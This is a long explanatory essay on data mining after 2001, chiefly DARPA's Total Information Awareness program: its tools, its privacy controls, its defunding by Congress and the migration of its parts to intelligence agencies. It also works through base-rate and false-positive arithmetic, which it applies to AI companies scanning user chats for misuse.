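# Lessons from post-2001 data-mining programs for monitoring AI conversations at scale

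## What it means to search millions of records for a few dangerous people

Data mining means using computers to search large collections of records for patterns of interest, such as signs that a person may be preparing an attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government used it to try to find terrorists. More recently, companies that run AI chatbots have begun to scan their users' conversations for signs of misuse, and they report some users to the police. Both the government and the companies face the problem that almost everyone whose records they examine is innocent, and the few people they want to find look much like the rest.

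*Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, observed that policy would be much simpler if a computer could pick out terrorists' digital tracks and monitor only their communications. No computer can, so the search has to include everybody's data, and an analyst will at some point look at records of people who have done nothing wrong.

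Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for advanced technology, until Congress cut off the program's funding in 2003. Its planners wanted experts to imagine terrorist plots and work out the purchases and journeys each would require, so that analysts could search databases for matching transactions. The government's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) conceded that only research could settle whether such sparse evidence could be found accurately enough for analysts to cope with the output, and that DARPA had no findings yet.

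In provider-side scanning, the company that runs an AI service automatically checks users' chats on its own systems. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Software flags a chat or an account, marking it for possible human review. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. If OpenAI concludes that there is an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, it notifies the police. A report that a company makes to the police on its own initiative is called a referral.

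Monitoring AI conversations differs from counterterrorism data mining in that a chat can contain a plain statement of intent, which an airline booking never does, and a company can close an account but cannot arrest anyone. But regardless of who runs a search or what records it covers, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how rare the real cases are and how well the system tells them from the others. Researchers worked this out for counterterrorism long before there were AI conversations to monitor.

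### Searching from a pattern and searching from a suspect

Much of the argument about data mining came from people who meant different things by the term. Computer scientists usually mean finding a pattern nobody knew about. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), a critique by an IBM engineer and a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, uses a similar definition but adds that the searcher then uses the pattern to predict something. Politicians more often meant matching particular people to a pattern, wherever the pattern came from. In 2004, a Pentagon advisory committee used an even broader definition that included any search by a government agency of databases with information about Americans.

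Ted Senator's 2009 conference paper, *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, uses credit scoring to distinguish discovery from matching. In discovery, a lender studies the records of past borrowers to learn which features go with bad debts. In matching, it compares a new applicant with those features and assigns a score. Discovery can be done without knowing anyone's name, but matching produces a judgement about one person, and the lender's rules for using the score determine what happens to that person.

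A pattern-based search starts from a description of suspicious behaviour and looks for anyone who fits it. For example, a bank may block a credit card because the latest purchases look unlike the customer's usual ones. The bank runs the same check on everybody and had no earlier reason to suspect this customer. The National Research Council noted in its 2008 study that many people have had a card blocked this way, because ordinary people often do things they have not done before.

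A subject-based search starts from a known suspect and looks for records and people connected with that person. A detective does this by hand when he checks which numbers have called a burglary suspect's telephone. Jonas and Harper's main example was the 2001 plot. Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the hijackers, was already known to US agencies as an associate of terrorists. He and another hijacker, Salem al-Hazmi, booked their tickets with the same address and the same Visa card, and a third man, Ahmed al-Nami, had given an address that Nawaf al-Hazmi also used when he applied for a Florida identity card. An investigator who started with Nawaf al-Hazmi could have found the other two through ordinary records. The example was chosen with hindsight, but it shows how little data such a search needs once it has a starting point.

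Subject-based and pattern-based searches overlap. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony defending the technology to a Senate committee, Taipale (2007) called them two ends of a spectrum. Two travellers who share a frequent-flyer number may be a married couple. If one of them is a suspected terrorist, the shared number is worth investigating, but to find that pair an agency may first have to search all the accounts for shared numbers. Chat scanning also mixes the methods. Software that checks everyone's chats for signs of planned violence is running a pattern-based search. The search becomes subject-based when a reviewer at OpenAI goes on from a flagged message to the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, or when the company looks for other accounts of a user it has banned.

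The quality of a pattern-based search also depends on where the pattern comes from. Baggage screening is a favourable case because passengers pack forbidden items often enough, many of them by accident, to supply plenty of examples, and an inspector can open a bag to check whether the machine was right. Terrorist attacks are too rare to supply many examples, so the searcher must rely on patterns that experts have imagined or look for anything unusual. The National Research Council expected little from the second approach. The more features of a person's life a system considers together, the more likely the combination is to be unusual, and most unusual combinations are innocent.

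### How to count the mistakes

A system that sorts people into suspicious and not suspicious can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an innocent person, or a harmless chat, that the system marks as suspicious. A false negative is a real case that it misses. Four quantities describe how often these things happen:

- The base rate is the share of all the people or chats examined that really are what the search is looking for.
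- The detection rate is the share of real cases that the system correctly marks.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly marks.
- Precision is the share of marked cases that are real.

The detection rate and precision are easy to confuse. The detection rate is the share of all real cases that the system marks, while precision is the share of marked cases that are real. Precision is what matters to an analyst with a list of names, or to someone on it. A system can find nearly every real case and still produce a list made up almost entirely of innocent people.

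The other three quantities determine precision:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of the population that is both dangerous and marked. The denominator adds the share that is innocent and marked, so it covers everyone on the list.

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are real cases, so the base rate is one in 100,000. The system is very good, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it will mark 9.9 of the 10 real cases. It will also mark 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. Only about 10 of the roughly 10,010 people marked are real cases, so precision is about 0.1%.

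Here, "99% accurate" means that the system correctly classifies 99% of dangerous people and 99% of everyone else. The result surprises people because they take the figure to mean that 99% of the people on the list are dangerous. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is no better a guide, because in the same population a system that never flagged anyone would be right 99.999% of the time.

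A list with a precision of 0.1% can still be useful. Before the search, any given person had a one in 100,000 chance of being a real case; a person on the list has a chance of about one in 1,000. The search has narrowed a million people to about ten thousand while keeping nearly all the real cases. That may be worthwhile if the next step is a quick look by a reviewer, but if the police visit everyone on the list, they will visit about 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous person they find.

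What does most of the damage here is the base rate. The same system, with the same two error rates, gives very different lists in populations of a million where real cases are more or less common:

| Base rate | Real cases marked | Innocent people marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

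Jonas and Harper used the third of these base rates in a medical comparison. If doctors gave all 300 million Americans a test this accurate for a disease this common, they would find 297,000 of the 300,000 people who had it and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the same thing about using lie detectors to screen government staff. It compared two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people taking the same test, which it assumed to be better than any real polygraph. One group was made up of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and the other of security agency employees, ten of them spies. Of the suspects who failed, 83% to 98% were guilty, depending on how strictly the examiners read the results. Of the employees who failed, 95% to 99.5% were innocent. The report warned against taking success in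 criminal investigations as evidence that the polygraph would work for screening, and added that its conclusions held for any test of similar accuracy.

This is also the statistical case for starting from a suspect. Real cases are far more common among people who share an address or a bank card with a known terrorist than in the whole population, and a mediocre test applied to them may give a better list than an excellent one applied to everybody. But such a search can find only people connected with someone already under suspicion, so it will miss a person who plans an attack alone and has never come to anyone's notice.

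A searcher who cannot raise the base rate has to lower the false-positive rate. The 1% rate that produced the list of 10,010 names would have to fall about a thousandfold, to about 0.001%, for half the people listed to be dangerous. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the list.

### Where to draw the line

Most systems score and rank people or chats, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which a case counts as suspicious. The National Research Council insisted in 2008 that technology cannot make this choice and a person must, because the right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake.

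Choosing a threshold is difficult because the scores of innocent and dangerous people overlap. Someone writing a thriller may ask a chatbot much the same questions as someone planning a shooting, and may get the same score or a higher one. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more dangerous people but also flags more innocent ones, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose the operators of the system in the example raised their threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, and this cut the detection rate to 70%. They would flag about 1,000 innocent people instead of 10,000, but they would miss three of the ten dangerous ones. Precision would rise to 0.7%, so more than 99% of the people on the list would still be innocent.

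The polygraph committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom had seriously broken security rules. Even on assumptions favourable to the test, a threshold low enough to catch 16 of the 20 would also wrongly label about 1,600 of the other 9,980 as deceptive. From its meetings with officials, the committee gathered that several agencies using the test, including the Department of Energy, instead set lenient thresholds under which few employees failed. Such a test might still deter some would-be spies, but it would miss most of the serious cases.

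Only a better test reduces both kinds of error at once. The National Research Council traced the errors to two sources, the data and the model. Data can be wrong because a clerk types a height of 6.1 metres instead of 1.6, or because a misdialled number connects a stranger to a suspect. Correcting the records helps with these errors but not with errors in the model. Every model simplifies, so it can leave out something important or treat a harmless habit as a sign of danger.

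The threshold for a given test should depend on what happens to the people it flags. The council compared refusing a traveller a seat on an aircraft with giving a traveller's records a second look. Officials should want to be surer before refusing the seat, so they should set a higher threshold for it. The corresponding thresholds for AI companies are the score that sends a chat to a reviewer and the referral threshold, the standard of evidence a case must meet before the company reports the user to the police. Senator described security systems in general as working in such stages, with the first tuned to miss as few real cases as possible and later ones to clear the people it wrongly flagged.

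To set any of these thresholds well, an operator needs to know both error rates, but missed cases are much harder to measure than false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that investigators can estimate false positives by checking a sample of the people a system has marked, which is laborious but straightforward. Missed cases lie somewhere among everyone else. Investigators can invent cases and see whether the system catches them, but this tests only the kinds of danger they have thought of. Checking a random sample of unmarked people avoids that limitation, but it is nearly hopeless when dangerous people are this rare. In the example of a million people, a detection rate of 50% would leave five dangerous people among the roughly 990,000 whom the system passed over. A review of 10,000 of those would most likely find none of the five, so reviewers could not tell a detection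 rate of 50% from one of 99%.

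## What Total Information Awareness was designed to do, 2002–2003

Before September 2001, John Poindexter had spent about six years trying to interest the intelligence agencies in software that would warn of terrorist attacks. He was a retired Navy admiral and President Reagan's former national security adviser, and he worked for Syntek, a contractor on a DARPA project called Genoa. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), he called Brian Sharkey, a friend from Genoa, the morning after the attacks, and they agreed to press DARPA for a much larger system. On 15 October Poindexter presented the plan to DARPA's director, Tony Tether, as "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism".

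Tether was receptive. In DARPA's 2007 interview *Dr. Tony Tether*, he recalled thinking on the day of the attacks that the government would turn out to have had all the data but failed to put it together. He took Poindexter to the Pentagon to get approval from Pete Aldridge, the under secretary of defense in charge of technology, because he thought Poindexter's involvement was more sensitive than the program itself. A court had convicted Poindexter in 1990 over the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold missiles to Iran and passed money to rebels in Nicaragua, but an appeals court overturned the convictions a year later. Aldridge agreed, and in January 2002 DARPA set up the Information Awareness Office with Poindexter as its director.

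Poindexter (2002), in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, compared finding terrorists to finding submarines in an ocean of noise. People preparing an attack have to travel, buy things and talk to each other, so they leave records. His deputy, Robert Popp, gave examples at a panel discussion covered by Government Executive's *Defense agency makes progress on homeland technologies* (2002): credit card purchases, applications for pilot's licences, and scientific degrees that might point to expertise with weapons of mass destruction.

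Millions of innocent people leave the same records as terrorists, so the plan depended on finding combinations. The National Research Council traced the idea to the September 2001 hijackers. They had taken flying lessons but showed no interest in taking off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, received deposits from abroad and telephoned one another. None of these acts was unlawful on its own. Investigators connected them once they knew whose records to look at, but TIA would have had to notice the combination beforehand, without a name to start from.

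DARPA was testing two ideas under one name. The first was that the government already held the data it needed, but analysts in different agencies lacked the tools to share and interpret it. The second was that the government would do better if it could also search records it did not hold, such as those of private companies. The public debate was almost entirely about private records, but most of the tools DARPA had working by 2003 helped analysts use intelligence their agencies already had.

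### From records to an analyst's screen

Suppose the experts who imagined plots for TIA had described one that required attackers to take a reconnaissance flight, get some specialised training and buy the ingredients of a bomb. To find people who had done all three, an analyst would need to search the records of airlines, training schools and chemical suppliers together. Some of the intelligence would be in foreign languages or on audio recordings, and the office had separate programs to translate and transcribe it.

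Genisys was the database program. In 2002 an analyst who wanted to search another agency's database had to know that it existed, get permission from its administrator, learn how it was laid out and work out what its labels meant. In Genisys, software agents would do these jobs, translating one question into the form each database required and combining the answers. Genisys would also attach probabilities to uncertain entries so that analysts could judge how reliable they were.

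DARPA's accounts of Genisys differed on whether it would create a new store of data. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a briefing for members of Congress, still described it as an "ultra-large all-source information repository". Two months later DARPA insisted that the records would stay where they were and that it did not plan a grand database of Americans' transactions. Leaving the records in place reduces the harm from a single theft or leak, but it gives less protection against an analyst, who could assemble much the same file on a person by querying the separate databases.

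Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) was the program for finding connections. Existing software could pick out names and places in an intelligence report, but it could not reliably tell who had met or paid whom. EELD's extraction tools were meant to recover those relationships. Its link-discovery tools would then compare them with known suspects and suspicious patterns of activity, and search other databases for missing information. A third set of tools would learn to distinguish suspicious patterns from innocent ones that resembled them. DARPA illustrated the need with a meeting that al-Qaeda held in Malaysia to plan the September 11 attacks. The CIA did not recognise the meeting's importance in time, and the participants were already in the United States when they were put on a watch list in August 2001.

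EELD was largely a tool for subject-based search, since it started from people or events already identified in intelligence reports. DARPA contrasted it with commercial data mining, which looks for habits common to large numbers of customers. But DARPA also wanted to find "sleeper" cells whose members had no known connection to any terrorist, and to find those it would have to rely on patterns alone.

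Genoa II, the successor to the project Poindexter had worked on at Syntek, was for the analysts who had to interpret the results. Someone who matched the imagined plot might be a bomber, or might be a farmer who had taken a course and gone on holiday. Genoa II would let analysts in different agencies set out the evidence for each explanation and challenge one another's reasoning online. They would pass the rival explanations to policy staff, who would estimate what might happen next and prepare options for a decision-maker. The program also included software, under the heading "Read Everything (Without Reading Everything)", to help analysts understand documents they had no time to read.

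The TIA program itself joined these pieces into a prototype. It ran on a private network inside one of the Pentagon's classified networks, with its main site at an Army intelligence centre at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. DARPA wanted the finished system to bring analysts ten times as much information and to give a warning within an hour of a triggering event. It was to hold patterns covering at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists, and to alert analysts even when someone matched only part of a pattern. None of these targets limited the number of innocent people the system could flag, though DARPA planned further stages of analysis to remove false leads. DARPA did not expect a full prototype until fiscal 2007.

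### Real intelligence and imaginary people

DARPA tested the analysts' tools on real intelligence. Nine military and intelligence organisations joined the experimental network, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to Government Executive, the network had 320 users by August 2003.

One group of users was investigating detainees at Guantánamo Bay and had many interrogation reports to compare. Popp said that TIA's tools revealed connections between detainees that the interrogators had missed and could use in later interviews. The investigators had also concluded that some detainees were not terrorists, and the analysts used those men's reports as a baseline for what an innocent person looked like. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the program's deputy director. The case also favoured the tools because the military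 already suspected everyone in the files, so the base rate of terrorists was far higher than in the general population. When the NSA tried TIA tools on its own much larger flow of data, they crashed under the load, a former official told Government Executive.

DARPA called its early results very impressive but classified the details. It also admitted that success was hard to measure because nobody can be sure a plot exists until it comes to light. It planned to record figures such as how many documents the system took in, how many patterns it found and how much time analysts gained for thinking, rather than a detection rate. Those figures might show that analysts worked faster, but not how many plots the system missed.

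DARPA used invented data for searches of everyday transactions. It created about 10 million imaginary people whose phone calls, travel and shopping produced billions of records. Researchers added people whose behaviour was odd but harmless. A "red team" of terrorism experts then planned attacks and inserted the transactions that each would require. University and commercial contractors tried to find those transactions.

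In the invented world, the researchers knew who the terrorists were, so they could count both the terrorists they missed and the innocent people they wrongly flagged. DARPA said that if its methods could not find the plots even there, it would have no reason to go on. Success would have proved less than failure, because the innocent people were only as varied as the programmers had made them. The Congressional Research Service observed that a full test might need real data "with all its flaws", and that this would bring back the privacy problem that the invented data had avoided. By May 2003 the work had produced no results.

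The program separated foreign intelligence from information about Americans less clearly than it separated real data from invented data. DARPA reported that the search tools in use on the network ran only on foreign intelligence. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the tests at Fort Belvoir as a whole used data about "U.S. persons" (a legal category that includes citizens) where existing law let intelligence agencies use such data.

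### The privacy controls inside the program

Poindexter's office also paid for research into protecting the privacy of the people whose records it hoped to search. Most of this work was done under Genisys Privacy Protection, which DARPA gave to the Palo Alto Research Center, a laboratory formerly part of Xerox. The central idea was selective revelation, in which an analyst would see only as much about a person as the evidence so far justified.

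In the imagined bomb plot, the software would strip names and other identifying details from the records before the analyst searched them. The analyst might learn that four people matched the pattern, but not who they were. If the match looked serious enough, the analyst would ask to see more, and would receive a name only after the appropriate authority approved the request.

A "privacy appliance", a piece of hardware and software between the analyst and the database, would enforce these rules. An oversight body would control it, and DARPA intended to publish how it worked. It had three jobs:

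- Access control would give each user only the data that the user's role allowed.
- Inference control would deal with facts that are harmless separately but identify someone when combined, such as a postcode, an employer and a date of birth. The software would keep track of what an analyst had already learned and cut off the supply at a set limit until someone approved more.
- An audit log that nobody could alter would record every search, and other software would look through the log for signs of abuse.

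The audit log addressed the danger that an authorised official would look up a neighbour or a political opponent. Anonymous records cannot remove that danger. In its May 2003 report to Congress, DARPA stated the general principle that, for privacy, "thou shalt not" is good but "thou cannot" is better.

It is uncertain how much of this would have worked. The National Research Council pointed out that databases that are each safe to release may not be safe once merged, and Genisys was designed to merge them. Researchers had also published few details of how analysts would work with records blurred enough to hide identities. No technique for hiding identities helps once an authorised user has asked for the full, linked files, so privacy then depends on whoever grants the authorisation. DARPA envisaged an outside authority but had not said which. Sweeney, in *Medical Informatics*, described a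 version of selective revelation in which software took the role of a judge deciding what the police may see.

The privacy tools were also due later than the tools they were meant to restrain. Analysts were using parts of EELD on real intelligence by early 2003, but DARPA scheduled the device that would guard the data for late fiscal 2004 and the software that would automatically detect violations for late fiscal 2006. It budgeted $3.9 million for Genisys Privacy Protection in fiscal 2003, just under 3% of what the office requested for all its programs.

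### The budget and the report to Congress

Officials and critics gave very different figures for the cost of TIA because the name could mean either the prototype or all the programs that fed into it. Aldridge told reporters that TIA would cost $10 million in fiscal 2003, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, arrived at $112 million. The Congressional Research Service explained the discrepancy by reporting that the office's programs came to $137.5 million that year, including $10 million to integrate them into one system. For fiscal 2004, DARPA requested $169.2 million for the programs and planned to double spending on integration to $20 million.

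The largest share of the 2003 money, $53 million, was for data mining and analysis, a category that also covered recognising faces from a distance and detecting disease outbreaks. Genisys and EELD together accounted for $25 million, less than the office planned to spend on translation and speech recognition, which drew little public debate.

Congress had intervened before these figures appeared. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had attached a condition to a spending law in February 2003. The administration had to explain TIA within 90 days, including its likely effectiveness and effect on civil liberties, or lose the funding. The law also barred the government from deploying any part of TIA without specific approval from Congress, except for military operations overseas and foreign intelligence about people who were not U.S. persons.

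DARPA answered with the *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program*, dated 20 May 2003. The report began by changing "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name, because the old name had given some people the impression that the system would compile dossiers on citizens. DARPA denied that it intended this. It said that its research used only lawfully obtained intelligence and invented data, and that TIA would not give the government access to records it could not already legally obtain. DARPA requested no change in the law, and listed dozens of statutes that might restrict or prevent searches of particular records.

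In its report, DARPA acknowledged that people have some protection because information about them is scattered, and that TIA could remove this "practical obscurity". It identified three dangers: the gathering of scattered facts into one picture of a person, break-ins by outsiders, and misuse by insiders. DARPA said that before using the tools, agencies should test their accuracy, build in safeguards against abuse, secure them against intruders, carry out a legal review and set up oversight with penalties for misuse. The Pentagon had already created an internal oversight board and a committee of outside advisers.

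DARPA said in the report that the tools must be "sufficiently precise", but it meant only that a search should return the records the analyst had asked for and no others. A search could meet that standard and still return innocent people who happened to fit the pattern. DARPA treated whether the patterns would find terrorists as a separate question, still under research. It also argued that TIA raised no particular concern about errors in personal records, since the errors would be there however anyone searched them. But an error in a shop's files can do much more harm when those files are used to search for terrorists, and the Congressional Research Service had warned in March that linking databases could compound their mistakes.

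### Was it research or surveillance?

The best-known attack on TIA was a *New York Times* column of November 2002, *You Are a Suspect*. Safire (2002) predicted that within weeks the government would combine commercial records with passport applications, divorce papers, toll records and neighbours' complaints to the FBI to create a file on every American. He was wrong about the timing, since the prototype was years from completion and DARPA had not begun to search private records. He had better grounds for his account of TIA's ambition, because Poindexter had told an audience that August that his list of transaction categories was "meant to be inclusive" and that he wanted to treat databases around the world as if they were one.

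Civil liberties groups objected most to searching people whom nobody suspected. EPIC's *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)* described a system that would open private data to law enforcement without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. This objection would hold even if the searches worked perfectly, because the government would still have to examine innocent people's lives to find the guilty. Other critics feared that officials would turn the tools to new purposes, and cited the FBI's campaigns against civil rights and anti-war groups in the 1960s and 1970s. Many doubted that the searches could work at all. Criticism continued under the program's new name. In ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), an American Civil Liberties Union official called both the program and the way the government was selling it Orwellian. Mark's *Wyden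 Questions Pentagon's TIA Report* (2003) reported that Wyden remained "deeply concerned" in June.

The Pentagon's main reply was that TIA was research. In November 2002, Aldridge told reporters that Poindexter "is developing a tool" and is "not exercising the tool", according to a transcript carried by the mailing list Politech. DARPA had developed stealth aircraft technology and the beginnings of the internet the same way, by building prototypes for others to use. TIA's defenders could add that research was the only way to learn whether the idea worked, and that the same budget was paying for the privacy controls.

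This reply was accurate about the part of TIA that alarmed people most, the search of ordinary people's transactions, which existed only in a simulation with imaginary shoppers. It was less accurate about the rest of the program. DARPA planned to apply the technology to "real-world data and real users to solve real-world problems" starting in fiscal 2003, and the agencies on the network were doing so. Aldridge had also said that the tools would go to intelligence and law enforcement agencies if they proved useful.

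The Department of Defense Inspector General took up this point in *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), published in December, after Congress had cut off most of the funding. The auditors found that DARPA had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a new system will affect personal information, and that none of its three main contracts for TIA's architecture required any work on privacy. They did not find that DARPA had violated anyone's privacy. DARPA's director replied that the law did not require an assessment for this kind of research, and that a police agency wanting to use the tools would have to do one itself. The auditors accepted that the law did not require one, but argued that DARPA should have done it anyway, because it was handing over the technology while still developing it, and controls would cost more to add later than to design in at the start.

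## How Congress ended TIA and where its parts went, 2003–2012

DARPA never kept TIA secret. It invited contractors to public conferences about the program, and technology journalists wrote about it. Most politicians noticed it only when national newspapers covered it. According to Privacy SOS, a website of the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, the first of those reports was John Markoff's in the *New York Times* on 9 November 2002. Safire's column appeared the same month, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then barred Poindexter from speaking publicly. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked the Pentagon's inspector general for an audit. In January 2003 Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, and several colleagues introduced a bill to restrict data mining at the Pentagon and other agencies.

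### The Wyden amendment and the vote to end the program

Congress chose Wyden's amendment instead. The Senate passed it unanimously on 23 January. The Pentagon then announced its two oversight boards, but Internet News' *Budget Panel Bans Funding for Data Mining Program* reported that negotiators from the two houses were "apparently unimpressed" and kept the amendment in the bill. Both houses approved a slightly modified version of the amendment on 13 February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, a guide to the laws that affected TIA.

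The amendment that required DARPA's May report also restricted how agencies could use the technology once it worked (U.S. Senate, *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003*, 2003). When a component was ready for use, no agency could deploy it or transfer it to another agency until the Secretary of Defense had told Congress how the agency would use it and what data it would search. Congress then had to pass a law that specifically authorised the component and funded it. The same rules applied to successor programs and to components that the Pentagon had already moved elsewhere.

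The amendment exempted foreign intelligence work only if it was conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States persons". The term "United States persons" covers permanent residents as well as citizens.

These rules assumed that TIA would continue and that Congress would decide later who could use it. The Pentagon seemed to expect the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, testified in March that the military did not plan to operate the finished system. He expected civilian law enforcement agencies to run it, under the supervision of Congress and the courts.

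By July the House and Senate disagreed about whether there should be a finished system. The House's Pentagon spending bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), repeated Wyden's rule that Congress must approve any deployment or transfer. Mark (2003), in *Congress Kills TIA Program*, reported that the House wanted to cut the money for TIA systems but continue research on data mining, privacy and security. The Senate's version, in the Congressional Record for 14 July, banned spending on TIA research by any part of the government.

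The Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, objected to the Senate's version before the vote. Its paper *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* argued that cutting off research might "end the debate before it has even begun", because nobody could assess a technology that Congress had forbidden anyone to develop. The Senate still passed the bill on 17 July.

The controversy that led to Poindexter's resignation came after the Senate had voted to end TIA. In late July, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, publicised FutureMAP, a project in Poindexter's office to build a futures market in which people would bet on the likelihood of terrorist attacks. Some economists defended the idea because futures markets can forecast commodity prices and elections quite well. The Pentagon dropped the project almost at once and forced Poindexter to resign less than two weeks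 later. Wyden said the discovery gave him another reason to keep pressing.

On 24 September the negotiators adopted the Senate's position, and the House approved the bill that day. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 on 25 September. "The lights are out," Wyden said, as quoted in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). At a Washington conference the same day, Stewart Baker, a lawyer, said that Congress and the public were overreacting and predicted that the government would need technology like TIA. He conceded that people would give up some civil liberties when agencies used it. President Bush signed the act on 30 September.

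### What the law closed and what it left open

Section 8131 of the act (U.S. Congress, *108th Congress Public Law 87*) barred the government from committing money from "this or any other Act" to TIA. It defined TIA to include the program under either of its names, any successor program in any department, and the individual components DARPA had developed. On its own, this language would have ended the work everywhere in the government.

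In the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the negotiators ordered DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately. They allowed the agency to keep only these projects from the office: one on detecting disease outbreaks, two on war games and a group on translating and transcribing foreign languages. According to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*, eight programs survived, five of them on language.

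The negotiators also declared that these projects were not components of TIA. But DARPA's budget documents had named several of them, including the outbreak detector and one of the war games, as technology it would build into the TIA system. Congress was in effect redefining TIA so that it could keep the parts it found harmless. Wyden said that none of the surviving projects was a data-mining project. That was clearly true of the war games and the translation software, but less clearly true of the outbreak detector, which was meant to search human and animal health databases for warning signs and had raised its own privacy concerns.

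The exception for intelligence mattered more. It exempted a program for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which the same section authorised. The money was to come from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, a classified budget that paid for work at the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. The section left the program's description to a classified annex, so the public could see what kind of tools Congress was protecting but not which ones.

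Congress allowed agencies to use the tools only in lawful military operations abroad or in lawful foreign intelligence activities conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". An agency could not lawfully run a pattern-based search through the purchases of everyone in the country, because it would be examining citizens too. It could use the tools to analyse intelligence about foreigners, including those inside the United States.

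The exception was looser than the Wyden amendment in two respects. It no longer required an agency to describe a component to Congress and wait for specific approval before using or transferring it. It also protected only citizens, while Wyden's text had covered "United States persons", which includes permanent residents. The House had already made the second change in its July bill.

Bush then weakened the annex in his *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). He argued that it accompanied the act but was not part of it, so Congress had not passed it in the way the Constitution requires for a law. His administration would treat the act's references to the annex as "advisory in effect". His objection to Congress making secret law was a serious one, but in practice the agencies had to obey only the limits printed in section 8131. The administration did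 not consider itself bound by any more detailed limits in the annex.

David Sobel, the general counsel of EPIC, which had campaigned against TIA, told IEEE Spectrum at the time that closing Poindexter's office was a positive step but did not end the government's data mining. "It drives them underground," he said of the projects. Wyden was more confident, and took the exception to mean that the government would not spy on law-abiding Americans on American soil.

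### Basketball and Topsail

The tools went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, that funded research useful to the intelligence agencies. ARDA already had a similar program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, for which it had awarded $64 million in contracts in September 2002. Government Executive found that at least six of the contractors also worked on TIA. Former officials described the program, which Congress left in place in 2003, as a spin-off of Poindexter's work.

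The Associated Press reported early in 2004 that some of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence offices. It cited congressional, federal and research officials, according to an excerpt in *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. But nobody had said publicly which projects had moved or what their new names were.

At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 2 February 2006, Senator Ron Wyden asked the heads of the intelligence agencies whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies when TIA closed. Much of the questioning that day concerned the NSA's recently exposed program of eavesdropping without warrants on people in the United States. In an extract published by his office, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Chiefs on Domestic Surveillance, Terror Threats* (2006), Wyden complained that Congress had no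 way to verify the agencies' assurances about that program. The replies to his question about Poindexter's projects are in the transcript of Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, said he did not know, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, said he had no knowledge of it. Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and the head of the NSA until the previous year, answered, "Senator, I would like to answer you in closed session."

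Shane Harris, a reporter who had followed TIA since 2002, later said he presumed Hayden's private answer was yes. Hayden's public reply showed only that the subject was classified. Harris's National Journal article of 23 February 2006 provided much stronger evidence. It drew on documents and anonymous intelligence sources to trace two of TIA's most important parts to ARDA.

One was the prototype that tied the other tools together. In late 2002 Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm owned by the defense contractor SAIC, won a $19 million contract to build it. Brian Sharkey, an executive there, had helped Poindexter propose TIA. After Congress cut off the money, he wrote to his subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the firm would now describe the work as "Basketball". Another employee reminded the staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

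Harris's sources identified the sponsor as ARDA. A public Pentagon document supported their account, showing that Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004 and that a research centre run jointly by ARDA and SAIC was testing it. The document also described Basketball in exactly the words that the 2002 contract had used for the TIA prototype. Even without the unnamed sources, there is good evidence that the work continued under a new name with ARDA's involvement.

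The other part was Genoa II, the software to help analysts and policy staff reason together. Harris's intelligence sources told him that ARDA had renamed it Topsail. The documentary evidence for the renaming is only circumstantial. In October 2005 the government announced a $3.7 million Topsail contract for SAIC and described the project's purpose in almost the same words used earlier for Genoa II.

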